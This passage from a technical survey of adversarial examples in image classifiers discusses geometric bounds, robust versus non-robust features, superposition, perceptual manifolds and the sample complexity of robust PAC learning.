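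We get a more direct limit by pairing images from different classes. If two such images are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. We pair as many of these images as possible without using any image twice, which is another optimal transport problem. Every classifier must then fail on at least one image in each pair. But in the four image datasets where distances between classes have been measured, those distances are much larger than the usual budgets, so this pairing would match few images or none.

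*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the related objection that concentration puts most of a class near its boundary if the class fills its region, but natural images might all lie near the centre. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that concentration alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. The evidence on volume and separation supports this view, at least for photographs at the usual perturbation limits.

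### Does higher resolution make attacks easier?

Whether or not the theorems apply directly to photographs, increasing the number of pixels does not necessarily make networks easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness, measured in ℓ2, grows by exactly a factor of b. The ℓ2 length of the image also grows by b, so the limit on robustness stays the same relative to the image's length.

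Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the larger digits. After adversarial training, the change needed to fool a network doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. Ordinary training therefore seems to cause the extra weakness.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have nearly the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images, which vary in more ways and so probably have a lower density U.

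Enlarged digits contain no new detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with high-resolution images and shrank them. They trained 192 networks of four designs, with and without defences, on images between 64 and 400 pixels wide. An image 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels wide. If images filled the cube evenly, the total ℓ2 change needed would stay about the same, so the mean squared change per value would fall by a factor of 39, whereas it would not fall at all if the extra pixels were just copies.

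For the most robust network at each image size, the mean squared change needed to fool 90% of correctly classified images fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and 23 for AI-generated images. The total ℓ2 change therefore grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7, while the ℓ2 norm of an image grew by a factor of about 6. Attacks became easier relative to the norm of the image, but the experiment doesn't show whether this comes from the geometry, the finer details in larger images or how networks process them.

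Geometry also predicts that causing a particular wrong label should not be much harder than causing any mistake. If inputs are spread evenly over a cube and each label covers at least a thousandth of it, reaching a chosen label adds at most about 1.5 to the ℓ2 distance, whatever the dimension. In the experiments, the mean squared change needed for a chosen label was on average 2.2 to 3.9 times as large as for any mistake, or about 1.5 to 2 times the distance. The ratio generally fell as resolution increased for images of seeds and food, but for AI-generated images it was highest at the largest size.

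### Human vision as a counterexample

If the theorems hold for every classifier, they should hold for people too. The theorems about changed labels require only that a classifier divide images into classes, which people do. But small perturbations influence people's choices only slightly and seldom make them mistake a cat for a truck. The theorems about error sets cannot be tested on people with photographs, because human judgment defines the true labels and so makes no errors by definition.

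Fawzi and colleagues argue that if people resist small changes, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. With 100 inputs to the generator, their limit on robustness is loose enough to allow for robust human vision. With many more inputs and the same smoothness, the limit would imply that tiny changes fool people. The researchers suggest that a realistic generator may need a different function for each class, so that it can jump between classes. The jumps would leave gaps between the classes, consistent with the measured distances between images.

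## The explanation from the features networks learn

The geometric theorems allow networks to be far more robust than those ordinary training produces, so they don't explain why those networks are so fragile. One explanation is that a tiny change to an image can reverse some of the patterns that best predict its label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the label, including patterns that people cannot see.

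### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built a small model of this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d other features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature.

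An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Their mean becomes −0.03y, the same as for the other class, and the averaging classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same budget hardly affects x₁, which is always 1 or −1. The small changes add up as in Goodfellow's linear attack, but here the classifier's weights are justified because the weak features help predict the label on unperturbed data.

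No classifier can avoid the problem in this model. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy is at most

δ × p/(1 − p).

The reliable feature, x₁, points to the wrong class on 5% of inputs, and a classifier that is 99% accurate can misclassify at most a fifth of those. So when x₁ and the weak features disagree, it must follow the weak features at least four times in five. The attacker creates the same disagreement on the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, which is 19% of all inputs. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

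More data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution. Attacks would also transfer between highly accurate classifiers, because all of them have to use the weak features and the same shift in those features would fool them.

The theorem uses the constant-in-the-ball definition of success, so it counts an attack as successful even though the attacked input, had it occurred naturally, would almost certainly have the label the classifier gives. With photographs, a person's judgment settles the label, and a person shown an attacked photograph of a dog still sees a dog. The theorem also does not show that photographs force the same trade-off, since an accurate and robust classifier exists for the image datasets where researchers have measured the distances between classes. Tsipras and colleagues accept that such classifiers may exist, but point out that networks may use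 fragile features anyway.

The experiments fit the model. On MNIST, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one gave them none. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust classifier, and adding more features made it more accurate but less robust.

### Rebuilding the training set

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real photographs. For them, a feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if

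E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over inputs and labels. It is robustly useful if the average is still positive when an attacker chooses the worst change δ within the budget for each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

In the model above, the reliable feature scores 0.90 before the attack and 0.84 after it. A weak feature goes from 0.03 to −0.03, so it is useful but non-robust.

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so the team used an adversarially trained network to filter them, treating the values in its last hidden layer as its features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took another image at random and altered it until its features matched those of the training image. They gave the altered image the training image's label. Patterns that the network ignored mostly came from the random starting image, so they no longer predicted the label.

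They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on real ones. As a control, they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 allows a typical change of about 2.3 steps per value on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
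| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

The third row is the most important because ordinary training produced some robustness once the data had changed, so the fragility of ordinary networks is not due to the training method alone. The new network can also have a different architecture from the one that supplied the features, so the images aren't simply an encoding of the first network's weights.

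But the rebuilt images come from a network that had already been adversarially trained, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure resembles distillation. The new network is also much less robust than the one that supplied the features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack and measured 18.93% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure. They consider this too low to show that robust features are enough for a robust network, which is fair, but the result does show that the training data affect robustness.

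### Training on images that look mislabelled

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the fragile signal matched the labels. They used PGD to change each training image slightly, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabeled the image to match. For example, a photograph of a dog, with a change nobody would notice, would be labeled "frog" in the new training set.

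When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the training set looked mislabeled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

In a harder version, the wrong label was always the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled a frog and every cat a deer. The visible object then predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would call dogs in the test set frogs. The trained network instead got 43.7% of test images right and gave the shifted label to 16.2%. When the team made the perturbations with a robust network, the result reversed, with 5.8% correct and 65.5% shifted.

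So the perturbations contained information about real frogs that helped a new network recognise them. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples exploit only accidents of one network's training, because learning an accident wouldn't help with new photographs. It also suggests that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same features. The team trained five architectures on these images, and those that learned the most from them were also the easiest to fool with the original network's adversarial examples.

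In the random version, the new network could also learn from robust features, because a small push towards "frog" makes them slightly more frog-like and the images start with no link between visible content and label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features and got 23.5% of test images right, so at least part of the 63.3% may come from this leak. On the shifted version, the same classifier scored only 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% is better evidence than the 63.3%.

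### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that a new network learns nothing useful from. His attack pushes the target network towards the wrong label while keeping the confidence of ten other networks, trained on the same task, high for the correct label. Any pattern that the networks share would push the other ten towards the wrong label too, so the attack avoids it.

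He then repeated the shifted-label experiment. In the table, the last two columns describe a new network trained on the perturbed images.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Transfers to a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
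| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fools the target network almost every time but rarely fools other networks, and a new network trained on the altered images learns only to match the visible animal with the shifted label. Removing every useful non-robust feature from a network would therefore still leave it open to attack.

Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile direction. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. But when a network is trained on 10,000 such images until it fits 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 is enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gives a robust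 network. The fragility in this example comes from overfitting, which the split-MNIST experiment had suggested was an unlikely explanation for ordinary digits.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed that some do, and that fixing the bugs in a network will therefore not make it robust. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, since the perturbations that a network learns nothing from are also the ones that don't transfer.

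I think the reply works as far as it goes, but one part of it is weaker than it looks.

They cite their finding that the network predicted the correct label more often than the shifted one, by 43.7% to 16.2%. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD in ℓ∞, the network predicted the shifted label more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Networks can learn from fragile features, but whether they rely on them more than on robust ones depends on the attack and its budget.

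Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature excludes almost nothing. In the earlier tilted-boundary example, where x₂ is always 0 on natural inputs, the score x₁ + 100x₂ counts as useful and non-robust, although all its useful information comes from the robust x₁. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition allows this. But such features can't explain the result of the shifted-label experiment. An attack on that score would change only x₂, and a network that learned from x₂ could not use it to classify natural inputs, where it is always 0.

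*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that don't, which it calls "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of patterns that also make up robust features, so they may be less alien than perturbations make them look.

### Whether the features help other kinds of learning

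Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful beyond training with labels. They tried three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. After training a network with each method, they trained a linear classifier on its internal values.

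Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images, and took the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised training. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.791 for images rebuilt from a robust network and 0.307 for images rebuilt from an ordinary network. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

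The transfer result is more informative than the usefulness scores. If shared data were enough to give networks the same weaknesses, the training method should matter less than it does. The usefulness scores are easier to reconcile with the claim that the features are real. Training without labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting those labels. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the features help with classification, so the features could be real without being useful for other tasks.

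### Features that share dimensions

Another account concerns how a network stores features, rather than which ones it uses. A layer with n units has room for n directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than n features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works when few features are active at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

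An attacker can make the interference large. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the attacker can raise every feature by 0.1. The feature's reading then rises by 0.1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.1, compared with 0.1 if the directions did not overlap.

Nelson Elhage and co-workers suggested in 2022 that superposition might cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Researchers can count how many features these networks represent per hidden unit.

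To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. The rarer the features, the more superposition the networks used and the more an attack increased their reconstruction error, except for a dip in vulnerability where features paired up in opposite directions. To reduce vulnerability, they trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks used less superposition than ordinary networks trained on equally rare features.

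This is causal evidence, but the first intervention changes superposition indirectly, by changing the data. Rarer features could affect robustness in other ways, although Gorton and Lewis expect any such effect to work against their result. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps must matter too.

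For ResNet18, a real ImageNet network, they could intervene only on robustness. Since nobody can count the features in such a network, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's values from a few active entries in a large dictionary of features. Reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They say they have no other hypothesis for this, but adversarial training might also make a layer's values vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

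They also found that attacked images activate more dictionary features. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step attack. The autoencoders had learned from clean images, so any strange input might activate more features. A comparison with random noise of the same size would have helped to test this.

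Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap by forcing a network's values through a narrow layer just before the class scores. In a linear toy network, the best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W maps the input to the narrow layer and w_j and w_k are the directions that the network reads for the two classes. PGD found almost this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. That agreement alone says little, because the formula is just the gradient and holds for any linear network. What overlap adds is that the attack also changes inputs belonging to unrelated classes. More telling is that transfer between toy networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike. Attacks on vision transformers with narrow layers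 showed the predicted pattern too. The team concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

### How much of image space a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient, as they did with CLIP, until the probability of "cat" reaches 0.9.

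Strictly speaking, this set has as many dimensions as the image space, since a small enough change in any direction leaves the network above 90%. The team therefore measures how many directions the samples vary in substantially, using the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If the variance is equal in 20 directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is 20.

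For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the network and roughly 20 for the images. The paper compares this 20 with the 3,060 from the first method, but the gap is very large under either method. On ImageNet, the ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for natural images.

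The team's explanation is that a set this wide comes close to every image, so a photograph of a dog is always a short step from the network's "cat" region. To illustrate, they model the region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance to it from a random point in the cube is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term is simple to derive. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a squared amount of 1/6 on average, and in the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, nothing reduces that difference. In the other d directions, the point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that.

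With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509. In the team's simulation, it fell to about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30. That is still a distance of about 7, four times the longest change the usual 8/255 budget allows. The toy model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but doesn't explain why adversarial changes are so small.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension. The ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, and a few of their samples looked like real horses, dogs and deer instead of noise. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

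This is a correlation, and adversarial training could reduce the dimension and increase robustness separately. Nobody has changed the dimension alone to test this. Part of the result also follows from the measurement itself. The samples start as noise that varies equally in every direction, so if a network becomes confident after a tiny move, the samples are still nearly the same noise and their ratio must be high. A high ratio therefore partly reflects how short the move was.

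One of the 18 networks is also evidence against the stronger claim that robustness requires low dimension. Its robust accuracy is 43.21%, yet the ratios for its classes range from 1,397 to 3,016. A network can apparently gain considerable robustness while its region for "frog" still extends in nearly every direction.

An earlier study points to the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues searched random flat slices of image space for images that a network classifies confidently. The fewer dimensions a slice needs before it meets the region of such images, the more dimensions the region must have. They also found more than 3,000 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which supports the 2026 paper's figure with a different method. But they reported that the regions had higher dimension in networks that were more accurate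 or more robust to corrupted images. Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers. The conflict may arise because resistance to corruption differs from resistance to attack, and because the two papers measure dimension differently. Until someone applies both measures to the same networks, it's unclear how general the 2026 trend is.

### Where the accounts differ

These explanations are largely compatible. A network that uses thousands of weak patterns has more to store, which encourages superposition. Adversarial training could discard those patterns, reduce the overlap and shrink the regions at the same time. The perceptual manifold describes a fragile network more than it explains the fragility, because something must make the region so wide. Fragile features and superposition are both possible causes.

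The shifted-label experiment partly separates these explanations. If an attack only had to reach the nearest part of an enormous region full of noise, the perturbation need not contain any information about real frogs. Ordinary PGD perturbations do contain such information, so geometry alone doesn't fully explain them, while Nakkiran's perturbations are much closer to what we would expect from geometry. Gorton and Lewis can account for the experiment by saying that the perturbations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, but they didn't test this.

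The difference between the accounts is clearer for larger networks. If superposition is the main cause, a network with enough room to give every feature its own direction should be much harder to fool, even after ordinary training. Extra room should make little difference if the main cause is useful but fragile features, because those features still predict the label. The experiments on vision transformers with narrow layers come closest to testing this, but they control the overlap between features only at the point immediately before the class scores.

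They also differ on whether a larger network can be robust without losing accuracy. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a robust classifier loses accuracy regardless of its size or the amount of training data. If the loss comes from giving up superposition, a larger network should be able to recover the lost accuracy. So far the loss on unaltered CIFAR-10 images has shrunk only from about 8 percentage points for Mądry's network to about 6 for the current record holder, which is larger and was trained on far more images.

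## How many examples robust learning needs on the Boolean cube

The CIFAR-10 robustness record passed 70% only after researchers trained a network on 50 million extra images, which suggests that learning to resist attacks takes more data than ordinary learning. For simple functions on the Boolean cube, theorists can calculate how much more, and the answer depends heavily on the definition of a successful attack. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the attacker must find a string whose true label differs from the classifier's prediction for it. The number of examples needed can then grow exponentially with the attacker's budget.

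### Counting examples

In PAC learning, the learner knows a class of functions that contains the target c, such as all monotone conjunctions (ANDs of unnegated bits), but knows neither c nor the distribution D. An algorithm PAC-learns the class if, for every target in the class and every distribution, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a hypothesis with error at most γ. The sample complexity is the number of examples this takes.

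For a class of N functions, a short argument gives an upper limit. A function with error above γ fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − γ)^m, which is less than e^(−γm). There are at most N such functions, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most N × e^(−γm). That is no more than δ once

m ≥ (1/γ) × [ln N + ln(1/δ)],

and the learner can then output any function in the class that fits. There are about 2^100 monotone conjunctions of 100 bits, which gives the 7,232 examples in the earlier experiments with FIND-S (for an error of 1% with 95% confidence). Doubling the number of bits roughly doubles the number of examples.

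For the robust version, Gourdeau and colleagues replace the error with the exact-in-the-ball risk. They call a class efficiently robustly learnable if the number of examples needed grows at most polynomially with n, 1/γ, 1/δ and the size of the target. The learner may output a function outside the class. Their lower bounds on the number of examples hold even for a learner with unlimited computing time.

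### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose half of all emails contain both "free" and "winner" and the other half contain neither. The target is either c₁ = x₁, which marks an email as spam if it contains "free", or c₂ = x₂, which does the same for "winner". On every email in the data, c₁ and c₂ give the same label, so a learner can output either one and have zero error. But if an attacker deletes "free" from an email that contains both words, c₁ labels the result 0 (not spam) and c₂ labels it 1 (spam). The learner cannot determine which label is correct, however many examples it sees.

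Wherever c₁ and c₂ disagree, any hypothesis h must be wrong about one of them. Its risks against the two targets therefore satisfy

risk(h, c₁) + risk(h, c₂) ≥ risk(c₁, c₂) = 1.

If a coin flip chooses the target, the learner's expected risk is at least 1/2, although the attacker can flip only one bit.

Gourdeau and colleagues extended this to every nontrivial class. A class is trivial if it has only one function, or two that disagree on every input, so a single example identifies the target. For any other class, they choose two functions that agree on a string z but disagree on a string one bit flip away. They then build a distribution in which each relevant bit nearly always matches z. If two bits are relevant and each differs from z once in a million inputs, there is a 98% chance that 10,000 examples all match z on both bits. The learner then sees the same labels for either target, even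 though nearly every input is one bit flip away from an input on which the two functions disagree.

Every string can occur under this distribution, so enough data would eventually reveal a mismatch. But under the theorem's conditions, the chance of a mismatch can shrink faster than 1 over any polynomial in n, so no polynomial number of examples is enough.

Ordinary PAC learning succeeds under every distribution, including those designed to defeat the learner, so the contrast with robust learning is real. But Gourdeau describes the distribution in this proof as quite unnatural, so the contrast may matter little in practice, and the uniform distribution is a fairer test.

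### What uniform data hide

Suppose the target is one of two monotone conjunctions, each an AND of 20 bits, with no bits in common, and an attacker can flip ten bits. A uniformly random string satisfies each conjunction with probability about one in a million, so nearly every training example is labeled 0 whichever one is the target. With up to about 363,000 examples, there is at least an even chance that both conjunctions label all of them 0, in which case the learner cannot tell from the data which is the target.

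About 59% of random strings have at least ten of the target's 20 bits on. In any of these strings, an attacker can turn on the rest with at most ten flips, which changes the true label to 1. A classifier that always answers 0 therefore has an ordinary error of about one in a million and an exact-in-the-ball risk of about 59%.

No other hypothesis does much better. In 83% of random strings, at least one of the two sets of 20 bits has ten or more bits on, so the attacker can satisfy one conjunction without satisfying the other. When all the labels are 0, the risks of any hypothesis against the two targets add up to at least 0.83, so they average at least 0.41. FIND-S failed in the same way when its target had 20 bits.

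*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* uses conjunctions of 2ρ bits to prove a general bound. For any constant κ below 2, and for large enough n, a robust learner needs at least

2^(κρ)

examples, so each extra flip in the budget nearly quadruples the requirement. With a budget of 20 flips instead of ten, the 363,000 examples in the calculation above become about 380 billion. The bound also applies to any larger class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including decision lists and linear classifiers.

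This result applies to much weaker attackers than the geometric theorems, in which about √n flips defeat almost any imperfect classifier. Diochnos and colleagues had also used geometry to prove a lower bound on the number of examples, but it grows as 2 to a power proportional to ρ²/n. At n = 10,000 and ρ = 50, ρ²/n is 0.25, while 2ρ is 100. The geometric argument holds for errors of any shape, whereas the newer proof relies on a single target that the learner can't identify, chosen from the simplest functions on the cube.

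### Budgets that a learner can handle

If ρ is at most log₂ n, then 2^(2ρ) is at most n², which is polynomial. The lower bound therefore leaves room for efficient learning at budgets of order log n, and Gourdeau and colleagues proved that monotone conjunctions are indeed learnable there. They assume that D is log-Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant α,

D(x) ≤ α × D(x′) whenever x and x′ differ in one bit.

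The uniform distribution has α = 1. If each word on a list appears independently in 1% of emails, α is 99. The example with "free" and "winner" has no finite α, because deleting one of the words produces an email with probability zero.

The algorithm is FIND-S, which drops bits that the examples show to be unnecessary. If inputs are uniform, n is 1,000 and the target has five bits, each example has a 1 in 64 chance of ruling out a given unnecessary bit. Then 634 examples are enough to find the target exactly with 95% confidence, which brings the risk to zero.

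A very long target is safe for a different reason. FIND-S never removes a bit that belongs to the target, so its conjunction can be wrong only on strings whose true label is 1. If the target has 60 bits, an attacker with ten flips can reach such a string only from one that already has at least 50 of those bits on, which happens in fewer than one in ten million draws. Targets of intermediate length, like the 20-bit one, are harder, but the number of examples they require is still polynomial at budgets of order log n.

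The same is true of decision lists, in which each rule tests an AND of at most k bits or their negations. Gourdeau and colleagues first proved this for k = 1, for k = 2 and for lists without negations, then extended it to every fixed k in 2022. The 2022 proof shows that the classifier's mistakes, which are the strings on which two such lists disagree, form a polynomial number of sets, each described by a formula made of short clauses that must all hold. If a formula has many clauses with no bits in common, log n flips are usually too few to satisfy all of them. If it has few such clauses, we can fix the values of their bits, which leaves simpler formulas, and repeat the argument. A low enough ordinary error therefore guarantees a low risk against log n flips.

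The guarantee is polynomial only in a formal sense, because the exponent of n in the proved bound is of order 32,768 for k = 2 and uniform inputs. The proof uses an ordinary learner as a black box, and a learner designed for robustness might need far less data. Gourdeau and colleagues also asked whether every ordinary learner that uses a polynomial number of examples is automatically robust against log n flips on uniform inputs. Their results for all the classes they have studied suggest that it is, but they left the general question open.

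### Asking about nearby strings

If a learner can ask for the true label of any string, it can identify a monotone conjunction of n bits exactly with n queries. In practice, a person may have to provide the labels, and computer-generated inputs can be meaningless to them. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies learners that can ask only about strings close to a training example.

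A local membership query asks for the label of a string close to a training example. Even with these queries, the total number of examples and queries needed on uniform inputs still grows exponentially with the attacker's budget ρ. The queries help little because the learner, unlike the attacker, doesn't know which bits matter. In a string of 10,000 bits, the chance that all 20 relevant bits are on is about one in a million, and turning on ten bits at random raises it by only about 4% in relative terms. The attacker does far better with the same ten flips.

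A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a hypothesis and a training example, and an oracle either confirms that the hypothesis matches the target everywhere within λ flips of the example or returns a string where they differ. If λ equals the attacker's budget ρ, robust learning is possible under every distribution. For finite classes, the sample-size formula is the same as in ordinary learning, because the argument still works when "error" means a mistake anywhere within ρ flips of the example. For conjunctions of 100 bits, 7,232 examples are again enough.

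The learner corrects its hypothesis after each string the oracle returns. A good learner for these conjunctions makes at most 100 mistakes before its hypothesis is correct, and the general bound is 100 queries per example, or about 723,000 in total. Gourdeau and colleagues also prove a better bound for conjunctions.

If λ is even one flip smaller than ρ, the guarantee fails. Suppose the data consist only of the string of all 0s, and the target is the AND of either the first ρ bits or the first ρ + 1 bits. Both functions are 0 on every string within ρ − 1 flips of it, so the learner cannot tell them apart with queries. With ρ flips, the attacker can turn on the first ρ bits, where the two functions disagree. The learner's expected risk is at least 1/2 however many queries it makes.

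Gourdeau and colleagues suggest viewing these queries as a form of adversarial training. In Mądry's version, PGD replaces the oracle but is less reliable because it can miss mistakes. This version also gives each altered image the original label without checking its true one, which seldom matters for photographs but often does for uniformly random strings. The result for λ < ρ is a reason to be wary of training against a smaller budget than the attacker's, although the proof uses a very artificial distribution.

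### When the label comes with the ball

Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the learner needs no oracle, because each training example's label applies to its whole ball.

The main results use the VC dimension V, which measures how rich a class is by the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of labels. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they cannot separate any four points in all 16 ways, so their VC dimension is 3. A class is learnable in the ordinary sense exactly when V is finite, and the best algorithms need a number of examples proportional to [V + ln(1/δ)]/γ.

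In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, whatever changes the attacker can make. But for some classes, the learner must be allowed to output a function outside the class.

For example, suppose 3,000 inputs have perturbation balls that do not overlap. Each function in the class answers 1 everywhere except at 1,000 points, which lie in 1,000 different balls. At most one function answers 0 at any given point, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose also that the data are drawn evenly from the 2,000 inputs whose balls contain none of the target's exceptions. After 1,000 examples, the learner has seen at most half of these inputs. It can choose a function with no exceptions in the balls it has seen, but that function's 1,000 exceptions must then lie in the other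 balls, and on average at least 500 will be in balls around the 2,000 inputs. Its expected risk is therefore at least 25%. A function that answers 1 everywhere has zero risk, but it is not in the class.

Montasser and colleagues combined infinitely many such classes into one class of VC dimension 1. A learner that must choose its output from this class cannot robustly learn it, however many examples it gets. Adversarial training therefore fails here even in an ideal form that always finds the function in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training data.

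Their own algorithm avoided the problem but could need a number of examples exponential in V. Two papers from 2026 removed this exponential dependence. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, did so when some function in the class has zero robust risk. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result and also found the best rate when no such function exists. In both cases, the worst-case number of examples matches that of ordinary learning up to a constant factor.

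For every subset of the training set, Hanneke and Shaeiri's algorithm finds a function in the class that makes the fewest robust errors on that subset. It then takes a majority vote of these functions.

The proof counts the training examples for which the vote would be wrong somewhere in the example's ball if the algorithm had never seen that example. Suppose there are q of these, and pick one such point for each. At least half of the functions trained without a given one of these examples are wrong at its point. When some function in the class has zero robust risk, every function trained with the example is right there. We can therefore tell from a function's mistakes at the q points which examples were missing from its subset. But a class of VC dimension V can produce at most about (eq/V)^V patterns of mistakes on q points, where e is about 2.72, which is too few unless q is at most 60V.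 With m examples, the chance of failing on an unseen example is then at most about 60V/m.

The algorithm can use a random sample of the 2^m subsets instead of all of them. The number of subsets it needs depends on the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, although for many natural classes it is close to V. Montasser proved that for some classes, an algorithm that relies on such training runs will fail if it makes fewer of them than the dual VC dimension, even with unlimited data. In ordinary learning, three runs and a majority vote are enough.

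These theorems assume that the learner knows exactly which changes the attacker can make. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) calls this a major drawback, because a real learner could not know this. The paper uses a more lenient standard, under which the learner only has to do about as well as the best function in the class would against a slightly stronger attacker. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, simple algorithms that nearly stay within the class can meet this standard, but sometimes no algorithm that stays entirely within the class can.

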